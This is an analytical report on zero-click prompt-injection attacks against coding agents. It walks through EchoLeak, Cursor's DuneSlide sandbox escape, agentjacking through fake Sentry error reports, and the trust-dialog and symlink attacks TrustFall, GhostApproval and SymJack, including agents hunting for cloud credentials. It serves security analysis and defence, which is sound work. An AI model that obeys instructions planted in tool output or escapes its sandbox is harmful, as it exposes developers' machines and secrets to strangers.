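# Zero-click attacks on coding agents through the content they read

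## How coding agents read and act, and what zero-click means

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and use the network to do software work. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The developer types a request in ordinary language and the agent works on it, often on the developer's machine and with the developer's permissions. As it works, the agent reads a lot of text, much of it from people the developer has never met. An attacker who plants instructions in that text may get the agent to work for them instead. Security researchers call such an attack zero-click if it succeeds without the developer doing anything unusual.

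Maloyan and Namiot (2026) date coding agents to 2024 in their research review, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*. Before then, programs suggested the next few lines of code, and later chatbots wrote code for a person to copy. A planted instruction could make a chatbot produce bad text, but the person could still read the text and discard it. An agent acts, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that this turns a problem of model behaviour into one of system security.

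### One small task, step by step

When a developer opens a project and types "fix the failing test", the model cannot act on the request by itself, because it only takes in and produces text. It needs the harness, the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions.

The harness starts by assembling the input. In Codex, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, this is a list of items: general instructions for the model, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the developer's standing preferences, the current folder and finally the request. Messages carry a role, and the roles have an order of priority, with system first, then developer, user and assistant. A server then turns the list into one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that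 models process. That single stream of text, with the user's request and any outside content side by side, is the context window. (Strictly, the term refers to the maximum length of the stream.)

The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run the test suite". The harness runs the tool call and appends the result to the stream as more text. It then sends the whole stream back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. For a failing test, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a plausible sequence: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Larger jobs can take hundreds of calls.

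The stream keeps growing as the agent works. Bolin notes that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, which saves computation. It also keeps a sentence from an error message in step two in the input when the agent edits files in step five, and again when the developer types the next request. Once the stream gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear at that point, and a restriction that the developer typed at the start could presumably disappear too.

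The developer chooses very little of what the agent reads. Anthropic tells users that they don't need to specify which files to read or which commands to run. Users also may not approve each action. In the mode that current versions of Claude Code start in, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. A developer who asks the agent to fix a test may therefore not see the text that steered it or the command it ran as a result.

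### What strangers can write

The agent reads some content through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. An MCP server is a program that uses this protocol to give an agent outside data or tools, such as access to a company's issue tracker or a database. The agent receives the server's results and its descriptions of its tools in the same stream of text as everything else it reads.

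| What the agent reads | Who can write it | When it enters the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files, including source code, READMEs, settings and instruction files for agents | The project's maintainers and anyone whose contribution they accepted | When the agent searches the project; some instruction files load at the start |
| Issues, pull requests and comments | On a public GitHub project, generally anyone with an account | When the agent works on a bug or reviews a change |
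| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or post on one | When the agent searches or opens a link |
| Package documentation | The package's publisher and contributors | When the agent looks up how to use a library |
| Error reports and build logs | Anyone who can make the software print text of their choosing | When the agent investigates a failure |
| MCP results | The server's operator and whoever wrote the data it fetches | When the agent calls one of the server's tools |

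The writers in this table have very different amounts of access. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) contrast READMEs with issues on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. A project's maintainers write its README, and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there needs a maintainer who is willing to harm the project's users. (Someone who has taken over a maintainer's account could also carry it out.) But any account holder can write an issue, and the agents that read it belong to the maintainers and often have more privileges than a visitor's agent would.

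People also cannot rely on looking at the page, because GitHub does not display some parts of an issue's raw text, such as markup comments and invisible characters, but most agents receive all of it. Nakibly and Babo, who both work at the security vendor Radware, describe the result as two documents, one for the maintainer and one for the maintainer's agent.

The harness treats instruction files as guidance by design. A project can contain a file of conventions for agents, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and Claude Code adds its contents to the conversation alongside the developer's messages. A stranger who controls such a file doesn't have to disguise instructions as data, because the file is meant to contain instructions. Developers also import "skills", packages of instructions for particular jobs, from public registries. Liu and colleagues point out that publishing a skill takes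 little more than a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

### What the agent can reach

Claude Code can read the project's files and, with the developer's permission, files elsewhere. It can also run any command the developer could run in a terminal. This access usually puts passwords and keys within reach, because developers tend to keep access keys for servers and cloud accounts in files or settings on the same machine. The agent can then send them out over the network.

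Harnesses can narrow this with a sandbox, an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and programs that the agent's commands can reach. A sandbox may not cover every tool, though. Bolin states that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

Liu and colleagues tested what a hijacked agent does with such access. They put a poisoned instruction file into five real codebases, gave the agent a normal coding task and recorded the commands it ran. Across 314 attack texts, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. Those figures come from mid-2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, so they are weak evidence of how often the same texts would work today. The agent's behaviour is more informative than the rates. When one planted text gave only the goal of obtaining cloud credentials, the agent searched the entire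 disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory because the first attempt was inefficient. Someone writing conventional malware has to anticipate how the victim's machine is set up, but a hijacked agent can work that out as it runs.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell an instruction from data

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when developers were building applications that pasted their own instructions and somebody else's text into one prompt. People mostly assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for* and first described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads. The attacker could steer a system without having access to it by putting text where the system was likely to retrieve it.

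They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. They also tried it on GitHub Copilot, which at the time only completed code. Text planted in a comment inside a software package could contaminate Copilot's suggestions once a developer opened the package in an editor, but the effect was fragile and grew much weaker in larger applications. Their list of delivery routes remains more relevant. Planted text can be found by a search or arrive by email without anyone being fooled. A separate route relies on tricking users into pasting the text themselves.

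Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor enters into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never executes the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model has no separate channel for data, because it uses everything in its input in the same way, to predict the next token. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

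Tool output arrives in the stream marked as tool output, and developers train models to give it less authority than the user's words. But in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that the style of a text outweighed its label in the models' internal activity. They wrapped passages of ordinary text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from that activity. Since the passages were identical across labels, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave the models text that real users had written, relabelled as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave this text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text.

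How strongly the planted command registered as user text also predicted whether the attack succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% when the command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. The internal measurements cover only four open models of moderate size, so it is still unknown whether the largest commercial models work the same way.

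Models don't obey everything they read. In another of their tests, Ye and colleagues found that a plain planted command succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. An attack built to exploit the confusion succeeded between 56% and 70% of the time. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection published in October, reports that attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs as judged by a model, or 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. That average includes some weak older models, and the best current ones resist more attacks. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test by the security firm Gray Swan. Still, a low success rate is not a security boundary, because an attacker can easily plant text in many places and needs it to work only once. As of November 2026, Nakibly and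 Babo still describe models as lacking a reliable way to separate instructions from data.

### From phones to coding agents

The term "zero-click" comes from phone security. In 2016, the Pegasus spyware, made by the Israeli firm NSO Group, reached its targets through text messages with a link they had to tap. By 2021, a version could enter an iPhone through Apple's messaging service because the phone's software processed an incoming file automatically. In the strict sense, a zero-click attack requires no action from the victim, whose phone only has to be switched on and able to receive messages.

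The "zero-click" label was extended to AI with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security discovered the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on June 11. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of Aim, which sold protection against this kind of attack. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

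An outsider emailed instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions. It put sensitive data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, and the request carried the data out. Several safeguards failed because they relied on false assumptions. The filter for planted instructions was designed to catch text addressed to an AI, but this email addressed its human reader. The filter that removed outside links covered only one way of writing them. The list of approved image sources included a Microsoft service that would forward a request to an outside server.

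Willison (2025), a programmer who helped popularise the term prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which the stolen data leaves when somebody clicks a link. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe both a version with a link the victim must click and one with an image that needs no click. EchoLeak therefore removed only the click at the end of the chain. The employee still had to use Copilot, and Reddy and Gujral's threat model assumes a victim who does so at least occasionally. Microsoft's vulnerability record, which Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces, rates the required user interaction as "none". TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* added "(almost)" before "any user interaction". That qualification seems fair, because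 a zero-click phone exploit runs on arrival, while EchoLeak took effect only when the victim used Copilot.

The term has a broader meaning for coding agents. Maloyan and Namiot apply it to attacks that need no direct user interaction and target agents with system-level privileges. Liu and colleagues include a Claude Code flaw in their collection that comes close to the strict sense used for phones. A project's configuration could run code before the developer saw the dialog asking whether to trust the folder. The attack didn't need to fool the model, because the harness ran the code before anyone had typed a request. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. In versions of Cursor before 2.0, the agent could run commands without approval after it visited a web page with hidden instructions. This case is closer to EchoLeak, because the agent was already working when it read the attacker's text.

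To cover both, this report from here on calls an attack zero-click if the victim only has to use the agent normally, for example by asking it to do an ordinary task. It is hard to say what counts as normal use. Many developers routinely open strangers' repositories, which some security teams consider reckless. A developer who answers "yes" to a trust dialog has clicked something, and so has one who installed a skill from a public registry. People can even disagree about whether choosing the task counts as a step. Ravia distinguished EchoLeak from earlier attacks in which the user explicitly pointed a chatbot at the malicious material. By that standard, an attack contained in an issue is not zero-click if the developer told the agent to fix that particular issue. It is zero-click under this report's definition, because fixing issues is a normal use of the agent.

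## The case that the user made no mistake and the product is at fault

Several of the teams that find these attacks would say that a developer who asks an agent for the ordinary work it exists to do has done nothing wrong. The agent fetched hostile text without being asked, and the product let that text control what ran on the machine. Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds AI agents for automated penetration testing, gives a version of this view in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). After attacking three vendors' agents, Meged said that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" every time, and that the vulnerabilities were "in how the harness made trust decisions".

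Two studies from mid-2026 make the case in detail. Cato Networks found bugs in Cursor that outsiders could reach only through the agent, and Tenet Security got agents at real companies to run its code by planting fake error reports. Tenet's study has the bigger numbers, but Cato's better supports blaming the product.

### DuneSlide

DuneSlide is Cato's name for two flaws in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In *DuneSlide*, Ravia (2026) describes how the flaws could turn an ordinary request into remote code execution, which lets an outsider run code of their choice on the victim's machine. Ravia leads Cato AI Labs, formerly the research department of Aim Security, which found EchoLeak. Cato sells network security, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such flaws.

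Version 2 of Cursor ran the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox without asking the developer first. This was sensible, since people who have to approve every command tend to stop reading them. But it also moved the decision to run a command from the developer to Cursor, so if the sandbox failed, the developer had no chance to reject a harmful command.

The attack starts with a harmless request from the user. To carry it out, the agent calls an MCP server or searches the web, and the result contains text that the attacker planted. The server does not have to be malicious. Ravia's example is the official connection to Linear, a service that teams use to track their work. The danger there would presumably come from text that somebody had written in an entry. The model follows the planted text and calls Cursor's own tools with values that the attacker chose.

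At this point an ordinary bug is enough to let the agent escape its sandbox, and Cursor had two. Its sandbox let each command write files in the folder where the command was running, normally the project folder. However, the agent could name a different folder, and Cursor added it to the list of permitted places without checking it. The second bug was in a separate check on whether a file was really inside the project. When Cursor couldn't work out a file's true location, it relied on the apparent one instead of refusing, and a hijacked agent could cause that failure. Either bug let the agent write outside the project, which was enough to disable the sandbox for later commands. Cursor has fixed both.

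Neither mistake is specific to AI. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026), the official record of the folder flaw, classifies it as path traversal, a familiar bug in which a program fails to keep file access within the intended folder. Most programs give a stranger on the internet no way to choose the folder in which a command runs on somebody else's computer, but a hijacked agent does. The core of Ravia's argument is that prompt injection exposes ordinary flaws in "code paths that were not traditionally considered part of the attack surface".

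MITRE describes the user's part as "no user interaction beyond a benign prompt". The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) likewise says there is "no click to fall for and no approval box to ignore".

### How Cursor's answer changed

Cato reported both flaws on 19 February 2026, and Cursor rejected the report four days later. According to Ravia, Cursor did so because its threat model did not account for misuse of MCP servers, even standard, harmless ones. (A threat model states what a product protects, from whom, how and under which assumptions.) On 26 February Cato escalated the report to Cursor's security team, which reopened it. Cursor confirmed on 1 April that version 3.0 would fix the folder flaw, and released that version the next day. It did not confirm until 1 June that 3.0 had also fixed the other flaw. In early June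 both flaws received official identifiers and a critical severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and Cato published its account on 1 July.

Cursor rejected the report on the grounds that stopping the attack wasn't its job, without disputing that the attack worked. Six weeks after the report, Cursor had shipped fixes anyway, and the only reason Ravia gives for the escalation is the severity of the flaws. That looks like a concession that the product was at fault, but only for two bugs. Cursor could repair its sandbox and still hold that customers are responsible for whatever arrives through an MCP server. The fixes alone don't show whether it gave up that position, and this account comes from Cato.

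We can also learn little from DuneSlide about how likely such an attack was, because Ravia gives no figure for how often Cursor's model acted on planted text. The case does show how much damage a successful injection could do. On 25 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in MITRE's record, but that was six days before Cato published the details. Ravia also wrote that Cato was in the process of disclosing vulnerabilities in "all popular coding agents". If that holds up, it will be hard to blame DuneSlide on carelessness at one company, but Ravia's post does not describe those other flaws.

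### Agentjacking

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes "agentjacking", Tenet's name for an attack that does not require breaking the sandbox. Tenet specialises in securing AI agents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) covered its launch on 17 June, eight days after the study's date, so the study also served as publicity.

The attack goes through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A site that uses Sentry includes a public key in its code so any visitor's browser can report a crash. The key can be used only to send reports, not to read them, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish, which was reasonable when only people read the reports. Tenet used such keys to send fake reports containing a "Resolution" section that looked just like Sentry's own advice.

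The attack takes effect only when a developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetches the fake report through Sentry's MCP server, treats its advice as genuine and runs the command in it with the developer's privileges. In Tenet Security's tests, the command started a test package that reported back to Tenet. A malicious version could have stolen the developer's access keys. Tenet describes the developer's part as "no user interaction beyond the developer's normal workflow".

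According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, Tenet found the public keys of 2,388 organisations by passive searching, for example in the code of websites and in internet scans. Only 71 of these organisations, about 3%, were among the top million sites on the Tranco ranking, so many of them are probably small. A stranger could send a fake error to any of them, but the search couldn't show whether they use coding agents, have connected those agents to Sentry or let them run commands. Press reports sometimes conflated the study's figures. The headline of Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, describes one fake report hijacking agents "across 2,388 organizations", which Tenet did not find.

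The count of more than 100 confirmed targets is better evidence, because it comes from real agents on real machines. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's test package, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. But Tenet Security wrote of more than 100 agents, which could belong to fewer than 100 organisations. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Tenet tested the attack against over 100 organisations, which would make the figure the number of attempts, not successes. None of these accounts gives both numbers, so the success rate is unclear. 100 successes would be a rate of about 4% if Tenet had sent fake errors to all 2,388 organisations, but over 80% if it had sent them to 120.

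The 85% success rate doesn't close this gap. The Hacker News gives it as a rate "against injected errors" across some of the most widely used coding assistants, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among them. Callahan attributes the same 85% to Claude Code alone. Most likely, agents that read a fake error ran the command 85% of the time. That would measure how easily this text fools an agent. An organisation's overall risk would be lower, since somebody there first has to send an agent to the right error log. The rate is high compared with the 56% to 70% that Ye and colleagues got with their tailored attacks, but not extremely high for a text that copies a trusted service's format.

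It is also unclear how many of the developers approved the command before it ran, and this gap matters more for the question of fault. Tenet's free hardening settings for Cursor and Claude Code, as Callahan describes them, require a person's approval for commands that come from outside tools, which suggests that at least some of the affected agents ran without it. But a developer who clicked "approve" on the fake fix would presumably have counted as a success too, despite having taken a step. So we can't tell from the figures how many of the 100 or more cases were zero-click.

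### The argument in steps

The case for blaming the product comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer asked for something that the product is for.
2. The agent picked up the hostile text on its own, and the developer had no realistic chance of spotting it.
3. A defect in the product turned that text into harm.
4. The maker of the product could have foreseen and repaired the defect, and the developer could not.
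5. So the fault lies with the product.

The requests were clearly ordinary. People connect an agent to an error tracker mainly so that it can look into unresolved errors, and DuneSlide worked with any harmless request that led the agent to the planted text.

It is less clear whether the agent picked up the hostile text on its own. It plainly did in the web-search version of DuneSlide, but in Tenet's attack the developer sent the agent to the error log. By the standard Ravia applied to EchoLeak in 2025, pointing an assistant at the malicious material matters. It matters only a little here, because a developer who asks about errors in general hasn't chosen the fake one. Tenet Security argues that a developer, unlike an agent, could check whether the application had really crashed. That may be true, but the fake advice looked the same as real advice, and a busy developer might well have followed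 it too.

Cursor's sandbox failed to do what Cursor had built it to do, which is a defect by anyone's standard. In Tenet's attack, however, no check failed. Tenet stresses, in a line that Hackread quotes, that "every action in the chain is authorized", and it calls the underlying problem a limitation of the models that nobody can patch away. A critic could fairly answer that a limitation shared by every model on the market is a known hazard of the technology, not a defect in one product. The best reply is that the defect lies in combining such a model with the power to run commands based on text from strangers, which the company chose to do knowing that the model can't reliably tell advice from attack.

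Even if that reply succeeds, it doesn't settle which company is at fault. Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and only added a filter for one specific string. According to HEAL Security, Sentry pointed to safeguards on the model's side instead. Barak Sternberg, one of the Tenet researchers, told TechSpective (2026) that neither company can solve the problem alone, because Sentry can't see what an agent does with an error report after fetching it, and Anthropic doesn't know a customer's business well enough to judge every action. He compares this to the early years of cloud computing, before the industry had agreed where the provider's responsibility ended and the customer's began.

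Greshake and colleagues had described indirect prompt injection in 2023, three years before Cato's report, so Cursor could have foreseen that strangers would steer its agent. The concern extends beyond firms that sell protection against it. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by the red team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, calls indirect prompt injection the primary threat to coding agents and lists malicious MCP responses among its routes. Cursor also repaired the damage within six weeks, which no developer could have done from the outside. For agentjacking there is no comparable repair, only ways to limit what a fooled agent can do.

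The argument that the user made no mistake and the product is at fault holds fully for DuneSlide. For agentjacking, it gives good reason not to blame a developer who never saw the command, but weaker reason to blame any one product.

### Whether this is a new class of vulnerability

Agentjacking, which Tenet calls a new class of attack, is an established technique, indirect prompt injection, delivered through an error tracker. Tenet's claim about where the weakness lies is stronger, and its later work supports it. In August 2026 the company presented similar attacks through Cloudflare, which shields websites from hostile traffic, and Datadog, which monitors software. When Cloudflare blocks a suspicious request, it records the request word for word, so any agent that later reviews the log reads the attacker's text. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access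 to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that this worked in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code, on a set-up that Cloudflare recommended. Tenet's researchers said of the three services that "they are the same shape", meaning that in each case an AI trusts the outside data it reads and can also act on it.

That is a pattern in how companies connect their tools, and fixing one service doesn't remove it. DuneSlide suggests a narrower class of flaws with a clearer remedy. In these flaws, software trusts a value because its programmers assumed that only the user could supply it, but a stranger can now do so through the agent. The label "path traversal" describes the coding error in Cursor but not this assumption. A programmer looking for path traversal would check data arriving from the network and might well skip a value set by the company's own agent.

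There is a decent case against giving this class of bug its own name. Almost any old bug fits once an agent can reach it, so the category could grow until it means little more than "bugs in agents". But a class also affects how a company handles reports. Help Net Security quotes Meged's complaint that vendors who pay a bounty for each bypass can treat each as an isolated bug, even when the same researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design. And if Cursor's threat model had included values that strangers can set through the agent, Cursor could not have rejected Cato's report on the grounds it gave.

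### The developer chose to connect the tool

Tenet's targets were exposed only because somebody had voluntarily connected a coding agent to Sentry. A person who gives an agent a new source of information arguably takes on the risk that the information is bad. Cursor's first answer to Cato seems to rest on a similar idea. NVIDIA, despite its warnings, also leaves the risks from manipulated output to the user.

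The reply is that connecting a service means trusting the company that runs it, but not everyone who can write to it. Linear's server did nothing wrong in Ravia's example. To see the danger in Sentry, a developer would have to know that strangers can file error reports, that the MCP server passes those reports on, and that the agent may take them for official advice. That is a lot to expect of someone trying to fix a crash, especially when Sentry describes the key as safe to publish. The objection also doesn't apply to the web-search version of DuneSlide, which needs no connected service.

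Even developers who knew all this could not have protected themselves just by warning the agent. Tenet told agents to treat tool output as untrusted, and they ran the command anyway. Sternberg told TechSpective that the agent mistakes the fix for the result of its own investigation, so it does not apply the warning about outside data to it. This is Sternberg's interpretation, not a measurement, but it fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge text more by its style than by its label.

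The objection is partly right, because the maker of an agent can't decide for every customer which tools the agent can use and whether it needs approval to run commands. Telling a legitimate package from a malicious one can also depend on knowing what the company normally installs. Sternberg advises companies to map where their agents operate and which data they read, starting with the tools that take in public data. But this is a duty for whoever sets the agents up, and in a large company that person may have nothing to do with the developer who typed the request.

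## The case that trusting a project makes its contents the developer's responsibility

Before a coding agent starts work in an unfamiliar folder, it usually shows a trust dialog asking whether the developer trusts the project. Vendors argue that a developer who answers yes accepts whatever the project contains, including files that make the agent run programs. In their view, if one of those programs turns out to be hostile, the developer made a bad decision and the tool worked as designed.

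The view rests on four claims. A project's configuration is code, even when it looks like a list of settings. Running a stranger's build script was dangerous long before agents existed. Only the developer knows where a project came from. Finally, a tool's protection has to stop somewhere, because a tool that never runs a project's code is of little use for developing software.

### How code editors arrived at the trust dialog

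In 2021 Microsoft added a feature called workspace trust to its code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Dias (2021) explains why in *Workspace Trust*. Installing a project's dependencies, building it and testing it all run its code on the developer's machine, so anyone who contributes to a project has to trust its authors anyway. The editor can't determine whether the code is malicious or where it came from, but the developer usually knows whether it came from their employer or a stranger.

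Each VS Code feature that could run a project's code used to ask for permission separately. Developers got a series of slightly different prompts, and the team had to add another whenever somebody found a new way for a project to run code. Workspace trust replaced these prompts with a single question, whether the developer trusts the whole folder. Anyone who answers no can still read and edit the code in a restricted mode, which switches off the features that run it.

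The team had first tried opening new folders in restricted mode and asking about trust only when a feature needed it. In user studies, people overlooked the notifications, thought they had broken something and spent their time troubleshooting. So the team settled on a large dialog that appears as soon as a folder opens.

Daniel Imms of the VS Code team defended that dialog in an online discussion in early 2026. The security firm Jamf had just described attackers who got developers to open malicious projects, often as part of a fake recruitment process. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) quotes Imms as writing that "it's really on the user to not dismiss the giant modal security warning". The attackers had used a feature that runs a project's tasks automatically. Imms said the team planned to change the feature's default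 setting, but that this wouldn't protect anyone who trusted a malicious project, because such a project has many other ways to run code.

### What a trusted project can run

Imms's point applies to coding agents too. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines what a project can run after the developer has trusted it but before they type a request. In Codex, a project's configuration can define an MCP server. A local MCP server is a program, and Codex started it as soon as the project opened. In Claude Code, a project's settings could change where the agent looked for ordinary programs, so the project could supply its own version of one that Claude Code runs automatically at startup. Neither method required the model to respond or the developer to approve a command.

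Datadog's researchers list many more routes, such as editor tasks and container settings, and conclude that no manual review can establish that a project is safe. Datadog sells a product that watches agents for this kind of behaviour, so it has a commercial reason to doubt manual review. But its advice to treat trusting a project "like running its setup script" is almost exactly what the vendors say.

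A firm boundary also helps a vendor decide which reports describe a bug. Under the vendors' position, a flaw that lets a project act before the developer has agreed to trust it is still a bug. Anthropic has fixed such flaws, including the one that let a project run code before the developer saw the trust dialog. In March 2026 it fixed another that let a project's settings skip the dialog altogether.

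### TrustFall and what the dialog leaves out

The first difficulty is that developers may not know what they are agreeing to. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) tested the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In all four, a project could define MCP servers and have the agent start them once the developer accepted the trust dialog. Each dialog preselected "Yes", so a single keypress was enough to start a stranger's program outside any sandbox.

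Gemini's dialog listed the project's servers by name, Cursor's included a general warning about them, and Claude Code's and Copilot's did not mention them. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that a project's server configuration could run code, and developers could trust the folder with the servers switched off. The newer dialog asked whether this was "a project you created or one you trust", and stated that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". But a program started this way could read any file that the developer could, including access keys and other projects' code.

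Anthropic declined the report. In its view, accepting the dialog is consent to the project's full configuration, so programs that start afterwards don't cross a boundary. Adversa AI, which sells security for AI systems, accepts Anthropic's right to put the boundary there. It objects that the consent is not informed, because a reasonable person would think the question is about the code in the folder.

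Imms had already answered this kind of complaint. The VS Code team deliberately kept its dialog short and general because it thought more detail would overwhelm people and because the editor can't know what every extension will run. Datadog's findings lend his answer some support, since a dialog that listed only the MCP servers would leave out all the other routes, and a short list might make a dangerous project look safe.

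Still, a general warning can describe the extent of the danger accurately, and the word "here" did not. Gemini's dialog also shows that an agent can name the programs it is about to start, at least when the project declares them openly. Adversa AI is right about the wording, though no wording could be complete.

Adversa AI also found that Claude Code's warnings were inconsistent. If a project's settings tried to switch off permission prompts, the developer got a separate red warning with "no" preselected. If the settings approved the project's own MCP servers, the developer got no extra warning, although those servers ran without the model doing anything. Anthropic answered that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one, not evidence that the other lacks a boundary. In its current security documentation, Anthropic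 describes a separate approval prompt for servers that a project defines. Anthropic also states that a cloned project can't approve its own servers while the folder is untrusted. This implies that it still can once the developer trusts the folder.

Other vendors now restrict new projects until the developer trusts them. When critics suggested opening every new folder in restricted mode, Imms doubted that VS Code would ever do it, since it would confuse people and change the product too much. By July, GitHub (2026) had announced that developers could browse new folders safely and trust them later. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* documentation now lists the default as restricted mode with a banner and no dialog at the start. Another editor, Zed, also opens new projects in a restricted mode and starts none of their MCP servers until the developer agrees.

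With this default, a hurried keypress no longer grants trust. However, VS Code disables agents entirely in restricted mode, so a developer who wants an agent's help checking whether an unfamiliar project is safe has to trust the project first.

### GhostApproval and SymJack

Vendors point to two decisions by the developer. One is trusting a folder, and the other is approving the permission prompt that many agents show before they change a file. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, describes an attack in which that prompt is wrong. The attack uses a symbolic link, a file that only points to another file. Wiz, a security firm whose products detect this attack, built a project in which a link with a harmless name pointed to a sensitive file outside the folder. The project contained instructions to edit the harmless-looking file, and when the agent followed them, it changed the sensitive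 one.

All six products that Wiz tested followed the link, but only three asked the developer before writing.

| Product | What the developer saw | The maker's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A request that named the link, before the change | Rejected the report; current versions warn |
| Cursor | A proposed edit that named the link, before the change | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A request that named the link, before the change | Fixed |
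| Amazon Q Developer | An undo option, after the change | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the change | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |

Anthropic told Wiz that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model" because the user had trusted the folder and then confirmed a permission prompt. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model had identified the link's real target in its reasoning, but the prompt named only the link. Wiz argues that consent requires accurate information, so the user's approval was not meaningful consent.

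An agent asks about a particular edit so that somebody who trusts the project in general can still refuse that edit, and this works only if the prompt names the right file. The vendors could argue that the earlier decision to trust the folder covers its links as well, but that would make the edit prompt pointless. Anthropic's position is much weaker here than in TrustFall, where the dialog was vague but did not name the wrong thing.

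Wiz reported the problem to Anthropic on 14 February. In July, Anthropic told Wiz that an internal review had led it to ship a warning about such links on 5 February, in version 2.1.32. Yet Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Neither company explains the mismatch. The February warning may not have covered every case.

Adversa AI's *SymJack* (May 2026) suggests that such gaps existed. In the attack, the developer approved what looked like copying a video file, but the copy overwrote the agent's configuration through a link. When the agent restarted, it ran the attacker's program. The attack worked on six agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. Anthropic rejected this report as out of scope too, but a few weeks later it added warnings to Claude Code for several of the cases. Adversa AI found that the main prompt still didn't point out some sensitive targets outside the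 project.

OpenAI also rejected the SymJack report, calling the attack theoretical and noting that the user approves the copy. Google classed it as users attacking themselves. SecurityWeek's *‘SymJack’ Attack Turns AI Coding Agents Into Supply Chain Attack Delivery Systems* largely agrees with the vendors' classification, arguing that the agents have no bug because they simply follow instructions. But it concedes that a developer would see nothing worth refusing, which weakens the case for holding the developer responsible.

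The fixes by AWS, Google and Cursor are weaker evidence against Anthropic's position than three independent decisions would be, though Wiz comes close to treating them that way. Google fixed GhostApproval in Antigravity but declined to fix SymJack at about the same time, possibly because Google's own dialog named the wrong file in GhostApproval, whereas in SymJack the developer approved exactly the command that ran. Cursor's fix is not independent evidence, since The Hacker News reports that Cursor's notice about the flaw credits both Wiz and Cato, the firm behind DuneSlide.

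AWS departs furthest from the trust view. The bulletin announcing its fix also covers a separate flaw in Amazon Q that allowed a project's commands to run, but only after the developer had trusted the workspace. Under Anthropic's rule, that would count as intended behaviour.

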